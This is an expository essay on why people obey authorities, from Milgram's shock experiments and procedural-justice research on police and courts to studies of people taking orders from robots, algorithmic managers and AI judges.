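# When people accept orders from AI agents and robots in charge

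## Orders, authority and obedience: the basic ideas

People have long taken orders from parents, officers and employers, and they now take some from machines. Software assigns shifts and delivery routes, security robots patrol buildings, and programs built on language models have begun to manage staff. Research on why people follow or refuse such orders combines old work on human authority, which supplies most of the vocabulary, with much newer work on robots and software.

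Suppose a wheeled security robot is standing by the door of an office building. As a woman walks towards the door, the robot says, "Please use the other exit," which is further from her car. Nothing blocks the door, and the robot has no arms.

If a map on her phone had suggested the other exit, that would have been advice, and nobody would have blamed her for weighing it against what she knew and ignoring it. The robot's instruction is a directive, which is an instruction that the recipient is supposed to follow because of who gives it. A human guard who sends people to the other exit doesn't have to prove that it is better, because the guard's position is the reason to follow the instruction. Much of the research examines whether a robot can hold that kind of position.

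The wording of an instruction doesn't determine whether it is a suggestion or a directive. If a scheduling system "suggests" a Saturday shift but offers less work to people who decline, the suggestion is effectively a directive.

Suppose the woman turns round and takes the other exit. She has complied, meaning she did what the directive said. She has also accepted the directive if she complied because she believes it ought to be followed. She may have thought the robot had every right to redirect her, or she may have thought it ridiculous and not worth a scene. Someone watching from across the lobby could not tell which. The difference would show if the robot were out of order, or if the detour added twenty minutes in the rain, because she would be more likely to take the other exit if she accepted the directive.

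### Power and legitimacy

Power is the capacity to get people to do things, by whatever means. Perceived legitimacy is a person's belief that an authority has a right to give orders and that people ought to follow them. Rightful authority is the moral or legal right to give orders, whatever anyone believes. A man in a stolen police uniform has perceived legitimacy but no rightful authority. An honest judge in a town that thinks every judge is corrupt has rightful authority that people there don't recognize.

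People often obey authorities they consider illegitimate. A courier may think that an app has no right to set the route but follow it because next week's work depends on it. Other people comply out of habit, because arguing is more trouble than complying, or because they would have done the same thing without the order. So a high rate of compliance is weak evidence of legitimacy. To learn whether people accept an authority, researchers have to ask them, or watch what they do when compliance becomes burdensome or nobody is checking. Much of the research on human authorities attributes belief in an authority's legitimacy to fair procedures.

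In 1959 the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven described five "bases" of power. Reward power comes from the belief that someone can give you something good, such as pay or better shifts. Coercive power comes from the belief that they can punish you. Legitimate power comes from the belief that they have a right to give orders and you have a duty to follow them. Referent power comes from liking someone or identifying with them, and expert power from the belief that they know more than you. All five depend on how a person sees whoever is giving the orders, so even a robot that can't punish anyone has coercive power over a person who thinks it can.

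### Milgram's experiment

In the best-known experiment on obedience, the authority could neither reward nor punish the participants. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Stanley Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven, Connecticut, area for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. He paid them $4.50 each and told them they could keep the money whatever happened after they arrived.

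Each volunteer met the experimenter, who wore a grey technician's coat, and a man who seemed to be a fellow volunteer but was an accountant whom Milgram had trained for the part. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The learner went into the next room, where he was strapped into a chair with an electrode on his wrist. The teacher sat at a panel of 30 switches that ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, with labels from "Slight Shock" up to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". He read out word pairs and tested the learner on them. For every wrong answer he had to give a shock, moving one switch higher each time. The shocks were fake, except for a 45-volt sample that the teacher received on his own wrist beforehand.

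The learner gave about three wrong answers for every right one. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, after which the teacher heard nothing more from him. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on.

When a teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four scripted prods in a fixed order. He first said "Please continue," then "The experiment requires that you continue," then that it was "absolutely essential" to go on, and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

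Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) continued to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Fourteen psychology students whom Milgram had asked to predict the result expected, on average, that about 1% would reach the end. Most of the men who obeyed were not calm. Teachers sweated, trembled and dug their nails into their skin, and 14 of the 40 laughed nervously. Some called the experiment senseless while they kept pressing the switches.

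As Milgram pointed out, the experimenter had no special power to enforce his orders, and a teacher who walked out lost nothing. In French and Raven's scheme, that rules out reward and coercive power, unless a teacher imagined them, and leaves legitimate, expert and referent power. This fits Milgram's own explanations, which were that Yale had a fine reputation, the purpose seemed worthy, the teacher had volunteered to help, and few people have a clear idea of what a psychologist may ask of them.

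Psychologists often use the word "obedience" in a narrow sense. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines it as requiring a legitimate authority, a demand that the person finds immoral, a felt conflict, and a resolution of that conflict in the authority's favour. Compliance is the wider term, and it also covers following instructions that raise no moral conflict, such as taking a different exit when told to.

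The 65% figure has become famous, but it belongs to one set-up. Milgram ran 23 versions, mostly with 40 people each. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of them, leaving out two in which obeying the experimenter meant stopping the shocks. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% went to 450 volts. The versions differed enormously:

| What happened in the version | Went to 450 volts |
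|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches and the participant only read the words | 37 of 40 |
| Learner pounded on the wall (the 1963 experiment) | 26 of 40 |
| Learner cried out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Shabby office in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 19 of 40 |
| Learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Experimenter left and a recording gave the instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter left and could be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 |
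| Two fellow "teachers", both actors, refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chose the shock level himself | 1 of 40 |

The bottom row matters most for the idea of a directive. Left to themselves, people almost never gave the maximum shock, so being told to must have played a part in the other conditions. In the pooled analysis, the strongest single influence was whether the experimenter explicitly told participants to escalate.

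The recording is the closest Milgram came to a machine giving orders, and it produced less obedience than a man in the room. That difference may not mean much, because results varied between similar versions. Haslam and colleagues treated the recording and telephone versions as the same set-up for their analysis, yet the results were 15 and 9. Milgram also ran one version twice with different actors and got 26 and then 20. Given this variation, the drop to 19 in Bridgeport, which textbooks use to show that a prestigious setting produces obedience, is not large. The pooled analysis found no reliable effect of setting.

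It also found, oddly, that people obeyed somewhat more when the person in charge appeared to be a fellow volunteer rather than a scientist. Haslam and colleagues suspect that this result is unreliable. Also, in the version where such a peer got high obedience (11 of 20), the experimenter had put him in charge before leaving, so he had the backing of the scientist's credentials. When the peer merely proposed shock levels, 4 of 20 went to the end, but the instructions in that version were also less direct, so the comparison isn't clean.

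### Stopping at 150 volts

No ethics board would approve Milgram's procedure now. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) instead stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first protests aloud in the version Burger copied. Nearly all later researchers have adopted this method. Of Milgram's participants who went past that point, 79% went to the end, so researchers can use the number willing to continue to estimate how many would have gone to the end.

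Burger tested 70 adults. *Obedience to Authority* (Uzelac and Yang) lists his other safeguards: he screened out vulnerable people, told participants several times that they could leave and keep the money, cut the sample shock to 15 volts, and had a clinical psychologist run the sessions with orders to stop at signs of serious distress. In the basic condition, 70% were ready to go on past 150 volts, against 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version, a difference that was not statistically significant. If people today behave as Milgram's participants did after that point, 79% of that group would have continued to 450 volts, or about 55% of the total.

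Later obedience experiments with robots copy this design, which produces high obedience rates at 150 volts. In Poland, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, found that 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches in the standard condition. Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, reports on another Polish experiment in which 88% obeyed a female professor and 90% a male one. These results don't show that Poles in the 2020s are more obedient than Americans in 1961, because a person who presses ten switches has done much less than one who presses thirty. A rate near 90% also leaves little room to detect anything that might increase obedience. Results with a robot in charge are best compared with results from a human in charge of the same ten switches.

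### What did Milgram show?

Milgram later explained his results by an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for what they do. The popular version is that ordinary people will blindly obey any order from a man in a lab coat.

Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, think this is wrong. (This is Alexander Haslam, not Nick Haslam of the pooled analysis.) They argue that participants continued because they identified with the scientific purpose and believed they were doing something worthwhile. Their best evidence is how participants responded to the prods. People tended to go along when told that the experiment required it, and typically refused when told that they had no other choice, which is the only prod that is plainly an order.

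This evidence is flawed because the experimenter used the fourth prod only on people who had already resisted three, so it would have looked ineffective whatever it said. A better test is to vary the wording, as Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney did in a 2014 experiment that Uzelac and Yang describe. Appeals to science, but not prods that sounded like orders, predicted that people would continue with an unpleasant task. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) reports a further test, which gave weaker support. Some participants were told that they were advancing neuroscience and others social science, on the theory that people identify more with "hard" science. The neuroscience group went further in two studies, but not in a third.

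The audio tapes from Yale raise problems for both camps. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports an analysis by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy of 136 recorded sessions. Participants who went to 450 volts broke the rules of the memory test in 48.4% of their shock sequences, most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Those who eventually quit had broken them in 30.6%. People devoted to the science should have followed the rules more carefully. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the experimenter's silence about the lapses worked as a kind of coercion, because the demand for shocks continued after the memory test had collapsed. But the tapes can't show what participants were thinking, and someone who believed in the science might also have rushed out of fear.

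Some critics doubt that Milgram's participants were fooled. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) notes that many doubted the shocks were real and that the standard account leaves this out. But psychologists writing in Scientific American reanalysed Milgram's data and found that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real. That answer deserves some weight, because anyone who had just gone to 450 volts could easily have excused themselves by saying they knew the shocks were fake.

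Blind obedience is the explanation that fits this evidence worst. People argued, agonised and often refused, and small changes in the situation moved the share who obeyed from almost nobody to almost everybody. Identification with the purpose probably explains some of the obedience. The reason people obey also matters for machines. If they obey because they believe in the project, they may extend some of that belief to a robot that speaks for a respected laboratory, and very little to a robot with no cause behind it. If they obey because they are stuck in an awkward situation, it may hardly matter whether a person or a machine gives the orders.

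### Machines in charge

The term "machine authority" covers three quite different things. One is the authority of robots in laboratories and public places, which give orders face to face, often to strangers, and usually cannot reward or punish anyone. This puts them in much the same position as Milgram's experimenter.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor and rate work, and it is most familiar from ride-hailing, food delivery and warehouses. Reward and coercion are widespread in these settings because the software can affect a worker's hours and income. High compliance in a warehouse is therefore weak evidence that workers think the system has any right to direct them.

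The newest kind is the language-model agent that runs a business. A language model is the sort of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and an agent is one that carries out long tasks with tools such as email and payment accounts. Like the scheduling software, this agent is an AI supervisor, a system that assigns, evaluates or disciplines human work. It can also hire a person and, unlike the scheduling software, explain an order and argue about it in conversation.

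Many of the robot experiments depend on Wizard-of-Oz control, in which a hidden person chooses the robot's words and movements while the participant believes that it acts on its own. Researchers use this method because a robot that misheard a protest or fell silent at the wrong moment would ruin the session, and because a human operator can deliver Milgram's prods in the right order at the right time.

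The method measures how people respond to a machine they believe is autonomous, which is often what researchers want to know. But participants who suspect that a person is controlling the machine may be obeying that person. The operator also has to judge when a hesitation counts as a refusal. Milgram's own experimenter got this wrong, and the tapes show that he often went beyond the four prods in the script.

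## How fair procedure makes human authorities legitimate

Milgram's volunteers had met the experimenter only minutes before he started giving orders, but people deal with most authorities, such as employers, courts and the police, for years. Many of those authorities' decisions go against them, and since the 1970s psychologists have studied why people so often accept them anyway. Their main answer is that people care how an authority reaches a decision and how it treats them, partly separately from whether they win. Psychologists call the fairness of this process procedural justice and the fairness of the outcome distributive justice.

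Lawyers had the idea long before psychologists did. In 1723 an English court considered whether Cambridge University should have heard the scholar Richard Bentley before taking away his degrees. *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory* (Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott, 2021) recounts one judge's remark that even God had not condemned Adam without first asking what he had to say. God already knew what Adam had done, and if a hearing is worth having even when the judge can learn nothing from it, its value can't lie only in getting the facts right.

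### Why people want a hearing

The founding book is *Procedural Justice* (1975), by John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor. They compared two ways of running a trial. In the adversarial system of American and English courts, each side gathers and presents its own evidence and the judge decides. In the inquisitorial system, which is closer to that of continental Europe, the judge or a court investigator gathers the evidence. In one experiment, students played a business game, and some stood trial on a charge of spying on their competitors. Even when they lost, students who had an adversarial hearing thought it fairer and were more satisfied with the verdict than those who had an inquisitorial one.

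Thibaut and Walker explained why people want a hearing by distinguishing two kinds of control. Decision control is power over the verdict, and process control is power over which evidence and arguments the judge hears. They argued that people in a serious dispute will give up decision control because somebody has to settle the matter, but will hold on to process control so that they can still influence the result.

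In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a longer list of what makes a procedure fair. An authority should apply the same procedure to everyone and over time (consistency). It should keep out prejudice and self-interest (bias suppression), use good information (accuracy) and let people appeal (correctability). It should also reflect the concerns of the groups it affects (representativeness) and avoid methods such as bribery and deception (ethicality). Control hardly features, except perhaps under representativeness and correctability. An auditor could check an authority's consistency from its files alone.

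If people value a hearing only because it might change the decision, a hearing after the decision should be worthless to them. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 with students working on a task, for whom an experimenter set a target for how much to get done. Some students had no say in the target, some gave their opinion before the experimenter set it, and some gave their opinion only after hearing the target, when they could no longer change it. All of them then rated the fairness of the procedure.

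Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke. People did value influence, since speaking before the decision raised ratings more than speaking after it. But even speaking too late raised ratings above those of students who stayed silent, which Thibaut and Walker's account can't easily explain. How much control the students felt they had explained some of the benefit of voice, but not all of it. Students who received relevant information about the task also thought the procedure fairer, so giving explanations seems to help, as listening does.

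Lind, Kanfer and Earley thought that the rest of the benefit came from the respect a hearing conveys. An experimenter who asks for your opinion when she doesn't need it is treating you as someone whose opinion counts. That explanation of the middle group seems right to me, but only a work target in a laboratory was at stake, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a late hearing would console someone who had just lost a job.

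Giving people a voice can also backfire. In the late 1970s the psychologist Robert Folger found that people who had a say and still got a poor outcome could be more resentful than people who had no say, especially when they learned that others also thought the outcome unfair. Folger called this the frustration effect.

Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler had already proposed a theory of what a hearing conveys, the group-value model (1988). It assumes that people learn part of their own worth from how their groups treat them, and that an authority speaks for the group. When a police officer is rude to a teenager while giving him a ticket, the teenager learns something about his place in the town. In 1992 Tyler and Lind extended this into a relational model of authority, in which people look for three things: neutrality, trustworthy motives, and signs of their own standing in the group. Voice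 matters in this model because listening is a sign of all three.

The model implies that treatment should matter less when it comes from outside the group. A tourist may not care much about a rude official in a country she'll never visit again, and a machine, by itself, has no group that anyone could belong to. Cropanzano et al. (2001) discuss the relational account alongside two alternatives. In the instrumental account, people care about fair procedures because these promise better results in the long run. In the moral account, people care about fairness because they think it is right. All three accounts can be true at once, and the 1990 experiment suggests that at least the instrumental and relational ones are.

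### Four elements and a causal chain

Later versions of the theory usually list four elements: voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. Suppose a supervisor in a care home has to decide who works on Christmas Day. She gives her staff voice if she asks about their plans before she writes the rota. She is neutral if she follows a rule, such as who worked last year, and applies it to her friends too. Respect covers both manners and rights, so she doesn't sneer at anyone's reasons or cancel leave that their contract guarantees. She shows trustworthy motives if she seems to want things to go well for the staff, for example by spending an hour trying to arrange a swap.

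Somebody still has to work on Christmas Day. The theory predicts that he'll resent it less and be less likely to ring in sick.

Trustworthiness is the hardest of the four to teach or to fake, because staff can't see the supervisor's motives and have to guess at them from the rest of her behaviour. Even so, the list has spread far beyond the courtroom. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* recommends it to rangers who catch people breaking minor rules in protected areas.

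Tyler argues that when an authority treats people fairly, they judge the treatment to be fair, and this judgement makes them more likely to see the authority as legitimate. Seeing it as legitimate then makes them more likely to comply, including later, when nobody is watching. The rival explanation is deterrence, which holds that people obey because they expect to get caught if they don't.

Tyler's book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) tested these steps on people in Chicago. In 1984 interviewers telephoned 1,575 residents, and a year later they called 804 of them again. The interviewers asked how often people broke everyday laws, such as laws against speeding, littering and shoplifting, how likely people thought they were to get caught, and whether they felt they ought to obey the police and courts. People who thought the authorities legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after accounting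 for how likely they thought they were to get caught. Personal morality, a person's own sense that an act is wrong, predicted compliance even more strongly.

By the second round of calls, some people had dealt with the police or the courts during the year, and Tyler knew what they had thought of the authorities beforehand. Those who felt the procedure had been fair had a better opinion of the authorities than their earlier answers would have predicted, and the fairness of the procedure affected their opinion more than whether they had won.

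Even so, people were reporting their own law-breaking and judging for themselves whether a procedure was fair. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep, two criminologists, made this their main objection in a 2017 review and again in 2020. Most of the research correlates one opinion with another. People who already trust the police may remember a stop as polite, so trust could lead them to see the treatment as fair, rather than the other way round. An upbringing that taught respect for authority could also produce the trust, the favourable memory and the law-abiding behaviour together. Nagin and Telep concluded that researchers had not shown that treating people more fairly makes them obey the law more. Tyler replied that they were rushing to judgement, since studies with very different designs and settings had reached similar results.

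Robert Worden and Sarah McLean compared video recordings of 411 encounters between police and citizens in Schenectady, New York, with the citizens' own accounts. Anthony Bottoms and Justice Tankebe, two criminologists, report in a chapter of the Meyerson and colleagues collection that the officers' behaviour on the recordings explained no more than 12% of the variation in how fair citizens thought it was. This doesn't refute Tyler's theory, in which perceived fairness produces legitimacy. But it is a problem for any authority that hopes to become legitimate by treating people better.

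### Trials on real police

The best answer to Nagin and Telep is an experiment that randomly varies how officers behave. Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues ran the first such experiment, in Queensland, Australia, where police stop drivers at roadblocks for random breath tests. An ordinary stop took about 20 seconds and consisted of little more than instructions for blowing into the breathalyser, according to *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* by Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues.

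According to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial*, an entry in a US government database of evaluated programmes, the researchers randomly assigned 60 roadblocks between December 2009 and June 2010. Half used ordinary stops, and half used a longer script built on the four elements of fair procedure. Officers using the script told drivers that the stop was random (neutrality), talked about the harm drunk drivers do (trustworthy motives), asked for their views on preventing crime (voice), and thanked them for their time (respect). Every driver received a survey to post back.

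Drivers who heard the script thought the stop fairer and were more satisfied. Of these drivers, 17.4% said the stop had changed how they thought about the police, compared with 12.5% of the others, but the question didn't cover whether their opinion had improved or worsened. The effects were also small. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, report them as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The effect was 0.18 for satisfaction and 0.07 for compliance, which was measured by whether drivers said they had done what the officer told them. Few people disobey police at a roadblock, so compliance had little room to rise.

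Drivers returned only 13.2% of the 21,000 surveys. The analysts randomised roadblocks but compared individual drivers, which makes small differences look more certain than they are if drivers at the same roadblock resemble each other. Still, a few extra sentences from an officer changed drivers' opinions of the stop, which is the kind of causal result Nagin and Telep had asked for.

*Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) describes a later trial of this approach in Scotland, during the police's Christmas road-safety campaign of 2013–14. The researchers matched Scotland's 20 road policing units in pairs and randomly chose one unit from each pair to use the new approach. Officers disliked the idea of a script, so they got a card of key messages to work into the conversation and a leaflet to hand out.

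Contrary to expectations, drivers' ratings of fairness and satisfaction improved over the campaign in the units that carried on as usual but not in the units with the cards and leaflets. The trial found no effect on general trust in the police or on their legitimacy, though all seven of its estimates were negative.

The trial is weak evidence that politeness does harm. Only 816 of 12,431 questionnaires came back, and 39% of those came from two of the 20 units, both of which had carried on as usual. The differences in fairness and satisfaction were significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard. But the trial was a fair test of whether the Queensland result would hold elsewhere, and it didn't reproduce it.

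MacQueen and Bradford offer several explanations, none of which they could test. Scottish stops already included a lot of friendly conversation, and over 80% of drivers gave positive ratings, which left little room for improvement. Officers following a checklist may have sounded scripted, and the extra messages may have kept drivers waiting in the cold. In a later presentation, *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*, MacQueen and Bradford point to police culture and "organizational justice", or how fairly officers feel their employer treats them. Scotland had merged eight regional forces into one only months earlier. Officers who felt that nobody had listened to them may have been worse at listening to drivers, though this is a guess.

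In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) tried something much more demanding than a card that takes a minute to read. Telep had earlier doubted the causal evidence. The team picked 120 high-crime residential streets, 40 each in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston, and paired up 28 officers with similar backgrounds. One officer in each pair got 40 hours of training in the four elements, with role-play, and the other got half a day on ordinary patrol tactics. The officers then worked their assigned streets for nine months.

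Observers who didn't know which officers had the training rode along on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions. Interviewers, who also didn't know, surveyed residents before and after.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the training (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Officers' overall fairness, as observers scored it | +0.39 |
| Officers' disrespect, as observers scored it | −0.51 |
| Residents' belief that police harass people on their street | −0.47 |
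| Residents' belief that police use too much force there | −0.34 |
| Residents' view of how fairly police treat people | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Legitimacy of the police on their street | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Legitimacy of the police across the city | +0.11 (not significant) |

The trained officers gave people more voice and were more neutral and respectful, although the gain in trustworthy motives was too small to be sure of. They also made over 60% fewer arrests, and recorded crime on their streets was 14% lower relative to the other streets while the programme ran. Yet residents didn't come to see the police as any more legitimate. Weisburd and colleagues say their findings don't support the full chain from fair treatment to legitimacy.

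The theory has a decent defence here. The survey covered residents of the street, many of whom may never have spoken to a trained officer. Trained officers also supplied only about half to 60% of police time in each place, so residents were still meeting untrained ones. But residents did notice less harassment and less force, so some effect of the training was reaching them. Their view of police authority still did not change.

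Pooled evidence also leaves it unclear whether fair procedure increases legitimacy. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises a review of 28 studies of police programmes that used at least one of the four elements. People who dealt with police in these programmes had higher odds of reporting fair treatment (by a factor of 1.47), of complying and cooperating (1.62), and of being satisfied or confident (1.75). The factor for legitimacy was similar, at 1.58, but it came from only seven evaluations and could have been chance (p = 0.148), so the estimate is too rough to show whether fairness changes legitimacy. The gain in compliance is the most encouraging result, and it doesn't require a gain in legitimacy, because people may simply cooperate more with someone who is pleasant to them.

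Meta-analyses of surveys find that people who perceive fair treatment also see authorities as more legitimate, and that people who see authorities as more legitimate report more compliance. Nagin and Telep consider these correlations ambiguous.

Experiments with imagined encounters have shifted perceived legitimacy more than the field trials did. *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’* found that participants who saw police treat someone fairly rated them as more legitimate than participants who saw them behave unfairly (3.28 against 2.80). The results may differ because this experiment compared good treatment with bad, while the trials compared good treatment with whatever officers normally did, which in Scotland was already pretty good. Both sets of results would make sense if authorities lose a lot of legitimacy by treating people badly but gain rather little by treating them better than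 they expect.

### When the decision itself is the problem

Outcomes matter as well. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, noted that people's satisfaction with an outcome depends more on whether the outcome was fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on whether the procedure was fair. They also argued that the two interact, so that procedure matters most to people who have just lost.

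Two studies suggest that this understates the importance of outcomes, at least when people feel strongly. Robinson and Evans (2025), in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, showed Americans a video of either a police car chase or a protest outside an abortion clinic, then had them read a court opinion that ruled for or against the authorities. Some opinions weighed both sides respectfully and others were one-sided. In the first study, agreeing with the ruling raised perceptions of the judge's fairness four times as much as respectful reasoning did, and in the second, ten times as much. Respectful reasoning had no effect on the perceived legitimacy of the courts.

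A defender of the relational model can point out that the model is about how an authority treats you, and these readers were spectators whom nobody had listened to or insulted.

Alam and Rai (2025), in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, asked whether anger at one decision spreads to an authority's other orders. They told 528 people about John, whom the local police had punished with a $1,000 fine and 100 hours of community service for a noisy but peaceful protest. Half read that he was protesting against government corruption, and the rest read that he was protesting against laws banning cruelty to animals. Those who read about the anti-corruption protest rated the police as less legitimate (3.15 against 4.50 on a seven-point scale) and were less willing to obey them in general (4.78 against 5.49). In a later experiment, Alam and Rai also varied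 the police's reputation for fair procedure, but only agreement with the punished act predicted willingness to obey.

The police in these experiments were imaginary, and people disobey more readily in imagination than in real life. The first result may also partly reflect judgements about neutrality, since someone who learns that the police treated a critic of corruption harshly may conclude that they are protecting the corrupt. The later experiment gave separate information about the police's reputation, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

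Alam and Rai also describe an earlier national survey in which people imagined the US Supreme Court upholding or overturning legal abortion. Giving people a voice made the Court seem more legitimate to those without strong moral convictions about abortion. For those with strong convictions, its legitimacy depended on the ruling. So fair procedure seems to work best when people can accept either outcome. Most orders at work, such as those about rotas and delivery routes, are of that kind, which may be why fair procedure appears to have more effect at work than in disputes over abortion.

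Bottoms and Tankebe take the objection further, arguing that procedural justice is only one of several things people expect from a rightful authority. The others are lawfulness (staying within its legal powers), distributive justice and effectiveness. Tyler and others have tended to treat effectiveness and outcomes as matters of self-interest, which give people little reason to feel obliged to obey. Bottoms and Tankebe reply that a person can judge that a force has lost the right to police a neighbourhood because it is useless or biased, without considering personal gain. Their example is Black Lives Matter, whose main complaint has been the high proportion of Black people among those killed by American police, rather than the procedure behind each decision to shoot.

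Some survey evidence suggests that people don't always put fairness first when they judge whether an authority is legitimate. When researchers asked 1,900 Americans what "legitimacy" meant to them in relation to the police, 37% gave answers about following the law, 19% about honesty and only 11% about fairness. In some African countries with weak states, effectiveness in keeping basic order matters most. *Perceptions of police legitimacy and its influencing factors* cites a Chinese study that put lawfulness first, distributive justice next, and procedural justice behind both.

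Bottoms and Tankebe also think that the model gets the timing wrong. They see legitimacy as a continuing dialogue in which those in power claim the right to rule, the people under them respond, and the rulers adjust their claim. People come to each encounter with their own and their neighbours' past experiences. That would explain why a polite stop, or even nine months of polite patrols, changes opinions of the officer but barely changes opinions of the police as a whole. Treating legitimacy as a dialogue also makes the theory harder to test, because a null result could always mean that the dialogue needed more time.

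### Fair treatment as a way to win consent

In the 1990 voice experiment, students who spoke too late to influence their target still thought the procedure fairer than students who never spoke did. A cynical manager could take this as a reason to announce redundancies first and hold a listening session afterwards, expecting less trouble.

In a 2005 review, the psychologist and legal scholar Robert MacCoun called procedural fairness a "double-edged sword." If people accept bad outcomes more readily when they are treated courteously, courtesy becomes an easy substitute for better outcomes, and it may quiet the people with the most reason to complain. Robinson and Evans cite related criticisms of police reform. Monica Bell argues that many Black Americans distrust the police for historical and structural reasons that more courteous treatment can't address. David Thacher worries that departments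 will improve how officers treat the public but avoid the harder question of when officers should use force at all.

Some researchers recommend fair procedure mainly because it makes people easier to govern. Meyerson and colleagues separate this from the moral case, on which officials owe people a hearing whether or not it makes them more obedient. The philosophers Antony Duff and Jeremy Waldron defend a version of the moral case. They argue that a court should hear a defendant even when his guilt is certain, because he can reason and explain himself, and sentencing him unheard would treat him as an object. On that view, the late hearing in the 1990 experiment had some real value, and the students had reason to appreciate it. The manager's listening session is wrong because she is using it to keep people quiet.

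A more practical reply, from Robinson and Evans, is that respectful language is unlikely to win over people who find a decision unjust or threatening, given how little it did in their experiments. That is reassuring about abortion rulings and police shootings, but less so about small unfairnesses, such as a rota that always gives the same person the worst shift, because the people procedure sways are those without strong convictions.

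Staff could judge which kind of hearing they are getting by whether it ever changes anything. In the dialogue that Bottoms and Tankebe describe, the people in power sometimes adjust. A supervisor who asks about everyone's Christmas plans each November and then posts last year's rota is not adjusting, and after a few years Folger's frustration effect should start to work against her.

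## Voice: whether being heard by a machine counts

Suppose the care home has a program draw up its Christmas rota. In November the program messages the staff to ask about their plans, and a carer called Maria replies that her son is flying home for the first time in three years.

Maria could value the question because her answer may get her the day off (the instrumental value of voice) or because asking her treats her as someone whose Christmas matters (its expressive value). A good human supervisor provides both at once, so they are hard to tell apart, but a program could use her answer well without having any regard for her.

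If people want to be heard because it can improve the decision, Maria should care only about whether the program can process what she typed and change the rota in response. If it ignored her answers, being asked would have no value to her. She might even prefer the program to a tired supervisor with favourites. People would distrust the program because they expected mistakes, and the more mistakes they expected, the more they should value a chance to object.

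If people want a hearing for expressive reasons, the program's accuracy shouldn't matter much. A supervisor who listens gives up some of her time and speaks for a group, and a program does neither. So a hearing before a machine should be worth less than one before a person, even if the machine decides just as well.

That prediction could fail in two ways. People may treat machines socially even though they know machines aren't people. In a 1994 study, people rated a computer more kindly when that computer asked for the rating itself. Or Maria may feel that the respect comes from the managers who set the program up to ask, so the question could please her even if the program never used the answers.

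### The robot-court experiments

The most detailed test of these predictions concerns judges rather than managers. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) had 1,710 Americans, sampled to resemble the national population, each read one of three stories about a man called John Smith. In one, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens. In another, he wants bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he wants a light sentence for manslaughter after robbing a bank and waving a gun at a teller, who died of a heart attack. John always loses, and in the third story he gets the maximum sentence of fifteen years.

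The researchers randomly varied three features of the story: whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was interpretable. The story described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. In a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider. Anyone could follow the interpretable reasoning on a flowchart and see how much each factor counted, while the other kind was too complex to describe simply. Readers then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The researchers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

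| Difference in fairness rating (in points) | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Human's lead over the algorithm, on average | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Gain from a hearing before a human | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Gain from a hearing before an algorithm | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gain from an interpretable decision by a human | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Gain from an interpretable decision by an algorithm | 0.43 | 0.26 |

Participants rated the human about half a point fairer than the AI, a difference Chen and colleagues call the human-AI fairness gap. The gap didn't differ significantly between the camera case and the manslaughter case, although the first depended on a smudge and the second on how much a man was to blame.

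In the second study, averaged over human and algorithmic judges, a hearing added 0.29 points and an interpretable decision added 0.30, which together equal the gap between the two kinds of judge. An algorithm that heard John and decided by flowchart did as well as a human who did neither, an effect Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". But a human judge who also holds a hearing and uses a flowchart still scores higher than the algorithm, so offsetting matters mainly where the human procedure is minimal, such as an office that decides on paper files because it has no time to see anyone. A machine could probably give all of those people a hearing.

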